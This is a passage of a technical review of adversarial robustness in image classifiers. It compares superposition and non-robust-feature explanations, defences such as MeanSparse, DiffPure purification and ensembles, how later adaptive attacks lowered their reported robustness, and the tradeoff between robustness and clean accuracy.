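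Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examines which features networks drop under adversarial training. In a 100-feature model like that of Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinarily trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network fewer features to store.

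The result fits the theory, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attacker's budget was roughly 1, or 10% of an average input's length, while a weak feature was never larger than 0.2, so the weak features were fragile by construction. They also weren't useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined, because the task was reconstruction and there were no labels for a feature to predict.

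### Do the two accounts compete?

Non-robust features and superposition are mostly separate ideas. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on how a pattern in the data relates to the label and the perturbation budget. Superposition is a way for a network to store features of any kind. Elimadi's explanation combines the two, since a network that gives up fragile features also frees up storage space.

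The two accounts lead to different predictions in extreme cases, however. If superposition were the whole cause, a network with enough room for every feature would be robust without any change to its data or training objective, whereas it would remain vulnerable if non-robust features were the whole cause. Neither account can be complete. In the example with pixels A and B, a classifier that uses B is fragile even though nothing interferes with it, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature can also be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it.

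Superposition explains the relabelling experiment less easily, because the perturbations taught new networks to classify clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine useful features that happen to interfere. This could explain the result if separately trained networks arrange their features alike, as Stevinson and colleagues found with correlated data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes an explanation between the two accounts, in which non-robust features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger, robust ones, so an attacker can change the small pattern alone.

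### Evidence from full-size networks

The evidence for non-robust features comes from standard image networks. The evidence for superposition is much less direct, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a full-size network or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a few features from a large dictionary, on ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. It could also mean that those networks' outputs are simpler for some other reason. At the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. But adversarial images are unlike ordinary photographs, and that difference might raise the count even without interference.

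Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89. Some of that agreement follows from the design, since all ten logits depend on only two numbers. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Interference in the last layer therefore can't explain most of the structure of those attacks, though superposition in earlier layers might.

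## Defences that stabilise internal features

A network's last layer receives only the features that earlier layers compute from the image, so if an attack on the pixels barely changes those features, the prediction should stay the same. Defences based on this idea match the features of clean and perturbed images, cluster each class's features more tightly, or filter out small disturbances inside the network.

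### Stable features and stable decisions

Let h(x) be the activations, or outputs, of a network's last hidden layer for an image x. The layer is stable at x if h(x + δ) stays close to h(x) for every permitted δ. Let wᵢ be the weights that turn these activations into the logit of class i, and let mᵢ be the correct class's lead over class i. Class i can't overtake the correct class y as long as

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 < \frac{m_i}{\|w_y-w_i\|_2}.$$

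The right-hand side is the distance from h(x) to the decision boundary, measured in features instead of pixels. Stable features aren't sufficient for a robust decision because this distance may be tiny. If a two-class network decides by the sign of one activation, which equals 0.01, a decrease of 0.02 reverses the decision. Stability isn't necessary either, because a second activation could change by 100 without affecting the decision if the last layer ignores it. The size of a change is also hard to interpret by itself, because a network can shrink one layer's outputs and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing any decision.

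*A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) divides defences into two categories that roughly match the two sides of the inequality. Defences in the first category make each class's features compact and well separated from those of other classes, which should increase the distance to the boundary. Those in the second remove fragile features or train the network to ignore them, which should reduce how far an attack can move h(x).

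### Matching an image with its perturbed copy

The most direct way to reduce that movement is to penalise it. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, add Gaussian noise to an image x to make a copy x′, and train on

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

L is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and D measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. For features, D is the ℓ2 distance. For class probabilities, it is −Σ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x′), summed over the classes j. Minimising this sum also pushes the network towards confident predictions, because it equals 0.69 when both predictions are 50% and 50%, but only 0.06 when both are 99% and 1%.

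Stability training leaves the noisy copy of each image out of the ordinary loss. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained on noisy images in the usual way, the network underfitted, and its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 to 5,065. Stability training slightly raised the score on clean images. On ImageNet, it raised a network's accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG images from 61.1% to 67.9% and barely changed accuracy on the originals.

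"Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training" (2016) trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and a copy with random noise added. The paper tests the method on compression, cropping and resizing, but not on adversarial attacks, and stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under a chosen perturbation. TRADES uses nearly the same training objective, but replaces the noisy copy with one perturbed to change the network's output as much as possible. Networks trained with TRADES remain robust when tested with AutoAttack.

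Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also used attacked copies. They added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls together the logits z of each clean image and its attacked copy:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\|_2^2.$$

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, up from a previous best of 1.5%, under a PGD attack that aimed at a chosen wrong class with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the 27.9% to 0.6%, mainly by running PGD for more steps.

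The penalty applies only at the points the training attack reaches, so training can lower it by making the loss surface harder for that attack to climb. Engstrom et al. found a bumpier surface around some images. TRADES shows that pairing can work, so the failure probably comes more from the weak attack used in training than from pairing itself.

### Compact and well-separated classes

Compactness losses leave out the perturbed copy altogether. The centre loss gives each class a prototype c, a learned point in feature space, and penalises the squared distance from each image's features to its own class's prototype. A network can reduce this loss just by shrinking all its features. The contrastive-centre loss prevents that by dividing by the distances to the other prototypes:

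$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{\|h(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|_2^2}{\sum_{j\ne y_i}\|h(x_i)-c_j\|_2^2+\kappa},$$

where κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Neither formula contains δ. A network could map every cat to one point and every dog to another point far away, and still have a decision boundary one brightness level from each photograph, if its function changes very steeply between the photograph and the boundary.

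Smith's main example is a 2019 defence from Mustafa and colleagues, which trains with a variant of the contrastive-centre loss. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures for ClusTR, a 2020 method that clusters features and trains without adversarial examples, are 91.03% and 0.00%.

Smith also puts defensive distillation in this category. That method trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T and removes the division after training, which makes the logits T times as large. This only masks gradients and doesn't move the decision boundary, but Smith counts it as greater separation between classes. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in 2016.

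These losses do better when combined with adversarial training, but it is unclear that they contribute much. A 2019 network that adds a metric-learning loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away, keeps 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the original network from Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. Stopping adversarial training early, without an added loss term, improves accuracy under attack by much more than that. Another method rescales features and class weights to length 1, so that only the angles between them matter. It keeps 53.74%, compared with 53.42% for plain adversarial training with early stopping on a network of the same size.

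Smith predicted that compactness losses would improve clean and robust accuracy together but left this for others to test, and the results so far don't support the prediction.

### Denoising and suppressing features

Defences in Smith's other category can act inside the network as well as through the loss. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that perturbations too faint to see in an image produced strong, noise-like patterns in its features. They inserted blocks that smooth the features across the image:

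$$h_i' = h_i + W\sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j.$$

Here hᵢ is the list of features at position i, and W is a learned matrix. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger when positions i and j have similar features. The original features stay in the sum, so the block can't erase useful detail completely.

Averaging cancels random errors, but not a perturbation that pushes every position the same way. The denoising blocks therefore need adversarial training to be useful, and Xie and colleagues trained their networks against 30-step PGD attacks.

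"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" reports an ImageNet network that kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps of targeted PGD at 16/255, twice the figure first reported for logit pairing. The same network without denoising blocks kept 52.5%, so the blocks contributed about three of the 28 points gained over logit pairing.

Channel suppression adjusts whole channels instead. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, found that adversarial images activate many channels that clean images of the same class seldom use. They attach a small auxiliary classifier to a hidden layer and multiply each channel k by that classifier's weight for the class c:

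$$h_k' = M_{k,c}\,h_k.$$

During training, c is the correct class. At test time the correct class is unknown, so the network uses the auxiliary classifier's prediction, which gives the attacker a second target. If the perturbation fools the auxiliary classifier, the network strengthens the channels of the wrong class and suppresses those of the correct one. A fair test requires attacking both classifiers at once. It also requires a comparison with adversarial training alone, because the method relies on adversarial training.

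### MeanSparse

MeanSparse needs no further training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a network that someone has already trained adversarially and add a filter at its activation functions. For each channel, they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over the training images. The filter then replaces any value a that lies close to the mean with the mean itself:

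$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues use a filter that blocks values within ασ of a channel's mean, where σ is the channel's standard deviation. The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about an image but give an attacker many places to hide a perturbation. A larger α blocks more values, and α = 0.2 would block about 16% of those in a channel with a Gaussian distribution. The researchers look for an α that improves accuracy under attack with little loss of clean accuracy.

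If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. An attacker who moves a value from 2.06 to 1.95 doesn't change the output, because the filter returns 2 for both. The filter therefore stabilises features within the blocked range, but it destabilises them at the edges of that range. Moving a value from 2.09 to 2.11 changes the output from 2 to 2.11, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.11.

MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.60%. Almost all of the robustness therefore comes from adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained network, MeanSparse left accuracy near 0% at the same budget.

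Even the gain of 1.57 points is doubtful. The filter's output is constant inside the blocked range, so its gradient there is zero and gives an attack no information about which blocked values to push past the threshold. Other values pass through unchanged and keep their gradients, so AutoAttack still works, but less well. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients. They ran separate black-box and adaptive attacks, but only on a small ResNet-18, and none of these attacks used backward pass differentiable approximation, the standard method for attacking through an operation with no useful gradient.

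RobustBench now lists results for Auto-PGD with that approximation, but not who ran the attack. The table includes RobustBench's result for CIFAR-100, also at 8/255.

| Dataset and base network | Base network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, *Robust Principles* | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
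| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adapted attack lowers the network's measured robustness to slightly below that of its base network, so there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse helps. This doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because the base networks faced different attacks and their figures are upper bounds too.

RobustBench now ranks the unmodified network from Bartoldson and colleagues first and MeanSparse second. In July 2026, Bunzel still ranked MeanSparse first, based on its AutoAttack result.

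### Oscillatory predictive learning

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported a higher figure for a network that never trains on adversarial examples. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, groups features into oscillators, each a list of N numbers with a total length of 1. With N = 2, an oscillator is a point on a circle. Each layer updates its oscillators three times:

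$$x_k \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_k+\gamma\Big[\Omega_k x_k+\mathrm{Proj}\Big(c_k+\sum_j J_{kj}x_j\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

Ω rotates the oscillator, c is the influence of the image, and J sets how strongly neighbouring oscillators pull on it. Proj keeps only the part of that pull that turns the oscillator, γ is the step size, and Π restores the oscillator's length to 1. If a perturbation turns one oscillator, its neighbours tend to pull it back. An attacker who also turns the neighbours could presumably use the same coupling to pull the oscillator away from its original direction.

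The network first learns, without labels, to predict its own features for one altered version of an image from another version. It then trains on labelled images in the usual way. Habibi and colleagues report that the whole process takes 358 times less computation than training the leading adversarially trained networks.

The oscillators start in random positions, so the main test was the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. It consists of two Auto-PGD attacks, here with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Habibi and colleagues also tested the network on CIFAR-10-C, whose images have ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog. The table shows how the parts of the method contributed on CIFAR-10. The transfer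 attack uses perturbations made with PGD against a separate ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack for randomised models | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% | – |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% | – |
| Oscillators only, N = 2 | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining, N = 2 | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining, N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% | – |

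Nearly all the robustness depends on describing each oscillator with two numbers instead of four. Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators described by two numbers are too tightly coupled for an attack to shift individual features, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will work.

The transfer attack is the main reason for doubt. It does not use the oscillatory network's gradients, yet it leaves accuracy six points lower than the white-box attack does, which is a recognised sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%, as expected if the gradients were informative. They also concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower robust accuracy further.

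The network's robust accuracy against the attacks combined is at most about 70.6%, and probably lower, since the attacks are unlikely to succeed on exactly the same images. The benefit of pretraining also falls from almost 12 points under the white-box attack to 3.5 under the transfer attack. Still, 70% without adversarial training would be remarkable if the network maintained it against an attack designed for it.

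The stable neural ODE (2021), a related defence, did badly in a similar test. It adds a block that pulls nearby features towards the same resting point. With this block, a strong adversarially trained network kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) attributes part of this accuracy to gradient masking, because a black-box attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did. When testers added perturbations made against the original network, accuracy fell to 64.20%, about two points below the RobustBench figure for that network without the block.

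## Cleaning the input and combining models

A defender can also protect a trained classifier without modifying it. Input cleaning processes each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. It works with existing classifiers and isn't specific to one kind of attack. An ensemble combines several models, in the hope that no single perturbation fools them all.

### Rounding, smoothing and compression

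Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, which can erase a small perturbation but can also enlarge it. With b = 3 there are eight levels, 0.143 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.40 rounds to 0.429, and it still does after an attacker lowers it by 8/255, or 0.031. A value of 0.37 also rounds to 0.429, but the same change takes it to 0.339, which rounds to 0.286, so the rounded value falls by more than four times the original change. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker who lowers all of them by 8/255 pushes 22% of them across a rounding threshold, and each of those falls by 0.143. The average fall is still 0.031, so rounding gives a linear classifier almost no protection.

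He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked this defence on CIFAR-10 and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without rounding. Some of that increase may come from the attack, which didn't follow the gradient through the rounding step and only checked afterwards whether the rounded image fooled the network. They also tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. With this filter, the average length was 0.205, slightly smaller than with no defence.

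Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing in 2017, which uses rounding and filtering to detect attacks. The classifier runs on the original image, a rounded copy and a filtered copy, and the system rejects the image if any two of the three lists of class probabilities differ too much. Rounding should remove small changes to many pixels, and filtering should remove large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks that ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that gives the same wrong answer on all three versions of the image. Warren He and colleagues found that the combination was not much harder to fool than rounding alone.

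JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the amount of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result. Fine patterns usually have larger divisors, so faint fine detail disappears. As with other rounding steps, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the compression changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well because JPEG and simple filters change an image very little. In the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues, a defence whose possible transformations included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction was one of the four that fell to 0% accuracy.

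### Replacing the image with a generated one

A more ambitious approach is to replace the input with the most similar image that a generative model can produce. Samangouei and colleagues did this in 2018 with Defense-GAN. They trained a generator G on clean images, so that it turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. To classify an input x, Defense-GAN searches for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

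by gradient descent from several random starting points, and passes G(z*) to the classifier. If the generator can produce only natural images, the perturbation should have no counterpart in its output.

This defence is weak because a classifier can also misclassify images the generator produces. If the attacker finds such an image close to x, a perfect search returns it unchanged. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits in the 2018 audit only because its search was imperfect.

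StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator, didn't fix this. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried a similar search with it on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Accuracy was 97.76% on clean images and 10.80% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 16/255.

### DiffPure and the choice of noise

Nie and colleagues proposed a different method, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model trained on clean images:

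1. Choose a noise level t*, on a scale where 0 is the original image and 1 is pure noise.
2. Mix the input with Gaussian noise, as √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where α falls as t* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001, removing a little noise each time.
4. Classify the result.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, t* is set to 0.1, which makes α about 0.90, and the model takes 100 denoising steps. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, more than five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel.

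Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean images, which is the size of the perturbation plus a term that grows with t*, the setting that controls how much noise is added. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content. In their tests, the best t* for three kinds of attack was between 0.075 and 0.15.

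The noise hides the perturbation less well than the comparison of single pixels suggests. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction, while a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. In the noisy image, the perturbation is therefore about ten times as large as the typical noise in its direction. Whether it reaches the classifier depends on the denoiser, a neural network that the attacker can also target. DiffPure also classifies only one purified copy, so it has no certificate like the one randomized smoothing gives.

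The best noise level depends on the attack used to choose it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and a shorter chain of denoising steps, and found that robust accuracy rose until the noise level t* reached about 0.2, while clean accuracy fell throughout. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image, according to how strongly the diffusion model would change it. This makes the purifier more flexible, but an attacker can try to influence the noise level.

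### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, about five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison. They also tested the gradient-free Square Attack, under which accuracy was 85.42%, and cited this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. Habibi and colleagues later made the same argument for their oscillatory network.

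For DiffPure, the argument was wrong. Computing a gradient through 100 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. Numerical errors in this method can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps and computed the gradient through those steps directly. With PGD and gradients averaged over random draws, this change alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. The usual approach at the time, treating the purifier as if it changed nothing, had left accuracy at 81.45%. That shortcut works for JPEG, but less well for a diffusion model, which noticeably changes even clean images.

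The next objection was to how random defences were scored. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing one purified copy underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. They therefore count an image as robust only if the classifier is right on all ten copies. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code of earlier tests, corrected them and repeated the evaluation. They also tested a majority vote over ten copies, which is itself a defence.

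The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same large classifier throughout.

| Evaluation | Correct answers required | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | One copy | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | One copy | 51.13% |
| *DiffHammer*, 2024 | All ten copies | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten copies | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten copies | 39.45% |

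The fall from 71% to 17% reflects both better attacks and a stricter test. When Kassis and colleagues scored a single copy, accuracy was 48.05%, close to what Lee and Kim had found. The stricter test, which requires ten correct answers, lowers accuracy even without an attack. *DiffHammer* reports that DiffPure's accuracy on clean images is 90.98% on average but 76.56% when all ten copies must be right. The stricter test makes sense for a login system or a spam filter, where an attacker needs only one success. For a system that processes each image once, the figures near 50% are more relevant. Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images, so the margin of error is about five or six points.

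Correcting the gradient code still made attacks stronger after 2023. On the ten-copy test, the ordinary full-gradient attack left 36.91% accuracy in the DiffHammer experiments and 17.19% with the corrected code. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients fails because different random draws have different weaknesses, so an attack should concentrate on draws that share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues found that this selection barely helped when the gradients were accurate. Against a majority vote, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 1.17 points, or three images.

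Later purifiers also proved less robust than first reported. GDMP guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when Lee and Kim used better gradients. Removing the guidance raised it to 38.44%, probably because staying close to the input also preserves the perturbation. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the gradient computation left out the guidance, which is the only way the input affects the prediction. When Kassis and colleagues included it, they measured 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 copies.

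### What purification does to a perturbation

The evidence now favours randomness as the main cause of DiffPure's robustness, rather than the original explanation that denoising returns an attacked image to the range of natural images. Nie and colleagues themselves found that a version with no randomness in its denoising steps kept 39.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.64% for the standard one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests attackers who also know the random draws, and concludes that purifiers mostly evade the attack's direction and can do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification rarely restores the network's response to the original image and tends to smooth the perturbation instead.

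Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. The guarantee that purified images look natural assumes that the denoiser works correctly on any input. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole system changes the input so that the denoiser itself produces an image of the wrong class. Their proof shows what the attack optimises but not how often it succeeds, so the case still depends on the measurements.

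Randomness makes an attack harder, particularly when the defender takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six out of ten are wrong is below 1%. Kassis and colleagues overcame this by replacing the ℓ∞ limit with a limit on visible difference and spreading smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13%, even with a vote over 128 copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two other diffusion purifiers under this attack and substantially better accuracy for its own. Given the record of earlier purifiers, that result needs testing by other researchers with an attack designed for TARO.

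### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. Transfer lets a black-box attacker build examples on a substitute model and use them against the target. Transfer is also the main obstacle for ensembles, because the same example can fool all the models that share a weakness.

An ensemble is meant to be harder to attack because the attacker has to fool every member, or at least a majority. This would be difficult by luck alone, but a white-box attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one large network and follow the gradient of its combined output.

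Linear classifiers show how much robustness an ensemble can add. Suppose two of them have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, and both give an image a score of 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can bring either score to zero, but bringing their average to zero takes a length of √2. With k such models, it takes √k, so doubling the distance requires four models with completely different weaknesses. Under an ℓ∞ budget, there may be no gain. If the two models use separate sets of pixels, the attacker can change both sets by the full amount, because the budget applies to each pixel separately.

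He et al. tested the argument on three combined defences: feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, and a set of three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three detectors took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. Adversarial examples made for one defence often transferred to others, which may explain why combining defences added so little. The tests used at most 100 images per dataset, but the attack on feature squeezing succeeded on almost all of them, so a larger sample is unlikely to change the conclusion.

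### Training models to differ

If ordinary models share weaknesses, a defender can train them not to. Pang and colleagues' 2019 method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), encourages members to disagree about the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. For each member, it takes the probabilities of the wrong classes and scales that list to length 1. With two members, the diversity is

$$1-\cos^2\phi,$$

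where φ is the angle between the two lists. If one member gives all its leftover probability to "dog" and the other gives it all to "truck", the diversity is 1. If both choose "dog", it is 0. With more members, ADP uses a determinant that measures the volume the lists span. A second term rewards uncertainty in the combined prediction, so that there is some leftover probability to disagree about.

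The formula contains no perturbation. It makes members differ in their outputs on training images, but one perturbation could still push all of them over their decision boundaries, even towards different wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP and twelve other defences in 2020. By their classification, the attack on ADP needed only a better search, with a suitable algorithm and enough steps. The original loss function was adequate, so the apparent diversity had mostly protected against a weak search.

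Two later methods target transfer more directly. DVERGE (2020) perturbs a training image until one member's internal features resemble those of a different image, then trains the other members to give the perturbed image its original label, so that they learn not to rely on the same fragile features. TRS (2021) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, as well as steep gradients around the training images. The TRS paper proves that dissimilar gradients limit transfer only if the models are also smooth.

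Both ideas have a stronger basis than ADP because they involve perturbations or gradients. But low transfer between members mainly protects against an attacker who has access to only some of them. In the example with separate pixels, the gradients are at right angles, so TRS's similarity penalty is zero, but an ℓ∞ attacker still doesn't need a larger budget. Any white-box gain there would have to come from the smoothness penalty or from training on perturbed images, and a single model can use either.

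### A multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) builds an ensemble inside one network. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts. Extra classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and a voting rule combines their predictions while limiting the influence of any one very confident layer. The idea is that an attacker has to fool every resolution and layer with the same perturbation.

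The defence seemed robust because it did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and because perturbations made against it looked like the attacker's target class, as they often do for truly robust networks. Later that year, a team including Carlini, Croce, Hein and Tramèr showed that the randomness and the voting rule were masking gradients. Standard adaptive methods cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 by more than 50 points, from 62%. Perturbations that make sense to people are therefore not reliable evidence of robustness.

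### Remaining uses and their cost

Input cleaning works best against attackers who don't know about it. Nie and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples made for it. The classifier got none of them right by itself and 89.58% right when DiffPure cleaned the inputs first. This could be useful against attackers who reuse existing examples, but the protection depends on the attacker not adapting.

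Purification provides some robustness against adaptive attackers but requires much more computation. On one graphics processor, DiffPure raised the time to classify a CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 seconds to 10.56 seconds. Voting over ten copies increases the computation by another factor of ten. Taking fewer denoising steps saves time but weakens the defence. In tests of DiffPure with full gradients, *ADBM* (2024) found that going from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 84.77% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.02%.

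Lee and Kim improved on DiffPure by purifying each image eight times in a row, starting with small amounts of noise, and voting over ten such runs. This gave 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it takes 4,700 denoising steps per image. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% with a single ordinary run. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, their purifier kept 42.15% and adversarial training kept 39.11%. That lead may not be real, because they could run only 20 attack steps and used the approximate gradients that Kassis and colleagues later improved on.

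Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, although Nie and colleagues had reported a benefit under a weaker one. One robust classifier kept 69.03% accuracy by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1 and 52.97% with t* = 0.2. The purified images probably differ from those the classifier learned to handle, which causes more errors than the purifier prevents by removing perturbations.

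An ensemble of k networks takes about k times the computation of one network, which is much less than diffusion purification needs. An ensemble is a reasonable choice against black-box attackers if its members have been trained to resist transferred examples. Against a white-box attacker, the defender would usually do better to use the same computation for one larger adversarially trained network.

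## Accuracy costs and robustness to other perturbations

An adversarially trained network is harder to fool than an ordinary one, but it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassify over 6% of clean test images, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation may still fail under another.

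### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. It has four premises:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One strong feature equals y in 95% of inputs and −y in the rest.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.
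- The attacker can change every feature by 2η.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction moves the centre of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that uses this average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

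This applies to every classifier. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean negative input with a wrong one. Such inputs make up 5% of the clean negatives, so a classifier with 1% clean error can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore correctly classify at most a fifth of the matching attacked positives, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. For any clean error e, the limit is 19e, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

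More data wouldn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because in this task the robust feature is imperfect and the attacker can reverse all the others. Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images, using datasets of different sizes. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets.

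### Are image classes far enough apart?

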